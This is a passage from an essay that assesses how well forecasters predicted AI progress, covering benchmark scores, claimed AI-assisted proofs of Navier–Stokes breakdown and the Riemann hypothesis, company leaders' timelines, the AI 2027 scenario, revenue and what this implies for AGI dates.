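Todd forecast higher scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro than most LEAP panellists did, and his forecasts were closer to the results. Steinhardt's forecasters had predicted a score of 52% on MATH in 2025, which surprised Steinhardt, who doubted that his own range would have gone as high as 50%. A model reached that level three years early. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had both argued about AI for years, did only somewhat better on the Olympiad. In a public exchange, Christiano gave gold by 2025 an 8% chance and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%.

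Todd blames his errors partly on how he read the scores. Going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20% on a curve like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, even though the gain looks tiny. Converting FrontierMath scores to odds, the ratio of problems solved to problems missed, makes this clear.

| Date | Score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2% | 1 to 49 |
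| December 2025 | 40% | 2 to 3 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 16 to 1 |

The odds rose about 33-fold in the first year and more than 20-fold in the next nine months. Someone who extended the first year's growth in odds would have predicted 96% for the end of 2026, whereas a straight line through the percentages gives 78%. (Epoch AI corrected the benchmark in between, so the scores aren't perfectly comparable.)

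The other cause was doubt about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. Todd says his forecasts often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. The LEAP forecasts of the time horizon look similar. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest published 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The LEAP forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's average since 2019. A four-month doubling time would have given 6.4 hours, and Todd forecast six.

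Part of the panellists' error was about how good AI already was. METR had tested Claude Mythos Preview in March but didn't add its 3.1-hour result to the chart until the survey was nearly over.

Some forecasts from this period overestimated progress. In December 2024 Ajeya Cotra predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025, and she reports on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that she overestimated nearly all of them. The exception was FrontierMath, on which OpenAI announced a score of about 24% a week after she made her forecast. Steinhardt's forecasters also overestimated progress on one of their four benchmarks, which tested whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attacks.

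Cotra's forecast for 2026 was more successful. She expected the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise from 154 to 169 over the year, and it had reached 167 by September. She had essentially extended the existing trend by one year. The result is some evidence for simple extrapolation from a broad index, at least over short periods.

### Whether the Navier–Stokes proof counts

The most striking error in the table is the date of 2054, but calling it an error depends on a proof that has not yet been officially approved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that this can happen. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof, along with a version in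 Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

Three days later the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its review process "deliberately unhurried". The institute offers $1 million for a solution but won't consider one until it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Under the current rules, the institute therefore can't give official recognition before late 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

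Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe OpenAI's proof is technically correct, although they find its 166 pages very hard to learn from. In the proof, an outside force pushes the fluid. Clay's statement of the problem allows this, but Scientific American describes it as an often-ignored part of the problem. On 20 November the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge claimed a breakdown without any outside force, but they haven't released a data file that others need to check a key step.

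The survey respondents may also have been thinking of a harder achievement. Martin Hairer, a mathematician who later joined OpenAI's advisory group, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to be solved. Human researchers were already close.

Even so, 2054 now looks far too late. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude has stronger confirmation than the Navier–Stokes proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof as correct. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in December the Clay institute had still not decided whether to award a prize for it. One could defend the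 survey date only by rejecting OpenAI's proof and also refusing to count a proof that a person and an AI found together.

The date was odd from the start because the same survey gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042. Respondents therefore expected machines to beat people at every task 12 years before a machine solved a famous open problem. The two dates are strictly compatible, since no human mathematician had solved those problems either. But the gap fits other signs that respondents come up with each date when asked, without comparing it to their other answers.

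Almost nobody else did well on this question. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, did predict it in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

### Forecasts that were too fast

Company leaders, by contrast, have mostly predicted progress too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. At his own company, Anthropic, this may have taken about ten. Observer (2026) quotes the head of Anthropic's coding tool as saying in January 2026 that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated, but Anthropic is not a typical employer of programmers. That same month Amodei said that AI was six to 12 months from doing most software engineering from start to finish. The 12 months aren't quite over, but OpenAI's agents still failed at most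 four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October, so this forecast will probably be too early as well.

As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests expecting something in six to 18 months if a company leader says it will happen in six. That would have worked fairly well recently, but it would have greatly underestimated the delays in self-driving cars. In 2012 Google's Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be riding in them within five years, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020, but years later its service still covers only certain cities.

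Self-driving cars have taken longer to develop than forecast because a car that handles 99% of situations is still unsafe, and the rare situations are the hardest to collect data on. Benchmark scores don't reflect this difficulty, since a model that solves 99% of the problems scores 99%. Forecasts about other work that needs very high reliability may be too early for the same reason.

The record of AI 2027 is more mixed. Its authors have compared events with their scenario several times.

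| When they compared | How reality was doing |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | About two-thirds of the scenario's pace |
| August 2026 | 70% to 90% of its pace |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead, judged by how much AI speeds up research |

The first grade implies a delay of only about a year. The scenario has AI passing the human level about 27 months after publication. At a steady two-thirds of that pace, it would take about 40 months, until the summer of 2028. Most of its authors had also expected events to move more slowly than the scenario. The November grade rests on METR's estimate for one company, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the whole scenario. AI 2027 underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

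AI companies' revenue has grown faster than most forecasters expected. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Cotra expected revenue at the leading companies to reach about $17 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.5 billion, although she suspects that the 2024 baseline she was given was too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

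How fast AI spreads through the economy depends on the measure. Todd reports that 5.7% of work tasks were AI-assisted at the end of 2025, compared with the 4% most panellists expected. But he and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he says there hasn't been one. These findings are compatible, because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of American GDP.

People who expected AI agents to change whole industries quickly have done worse. OpenAI's Instant Checkout, which lets a chatbot complete purchases, did poorly in a trial with Walmart, according to Observer. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still train and hire radiologists.

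### From test scores to dates for AGI

Forecasts of benchmark scores since 2021 have more often been too slow than too fast, but the size of that bias is harder to judge. Todd scored himself and chose which questions to discuss, though he reports his misses openly and several of the same errors appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's data. He also did this in October, when a forecast for the end of 2026 could already be shown to be too slow, if the result had come early, but not yet too fast. A fair comparison has to wait until the deadlines pass. The 2054 forecast is an extreme case, since it couldn't be shown to be too early for another 28 years.

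The errors aren't independent either, because the same few models raised the scores on all these tests. If five independent forecasts each had an even chance of being too slow, all five would be too slow about 3% of the time. If one common cause decided every result, the chance would be 50%, so a run of misses in one direction is more like one large surprise than many small ones.

This is still a surprise, and anyone who forecast a late date for AGI because they thought AI was years away from hard mathematics or long programming tasks should move that date earlier. Todd had expected a wide gap between solving benchmark problems and discovering something new, but in mathematics the gap was small.

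Some kinds of progress have come sooner than forecast and others later, so moving every AGI forecast earlier by the same factor would overcorrect. If a forecaster expects AGI in 12 years, the wait would be six years if AGI, like a mathematics benchmark, arrived in half the expected time, and 24 if, like self-driving cars, it took twice as long as expected. AGI includes both kinds of work, and under any definition that requires nearly all of it, the slowest part determines the date.

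There is also little reason to assume that the people who did best on recent questions have the most accurate AGI dates. When the Forecasting Research Institute reviewed its 2022 tournament, it found no clear link between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on the long-term risk of human extinction. Extinction risk is a different question from the date of AGI, but both require forecasters to extrapolate from events a few years away to something that has never happened.
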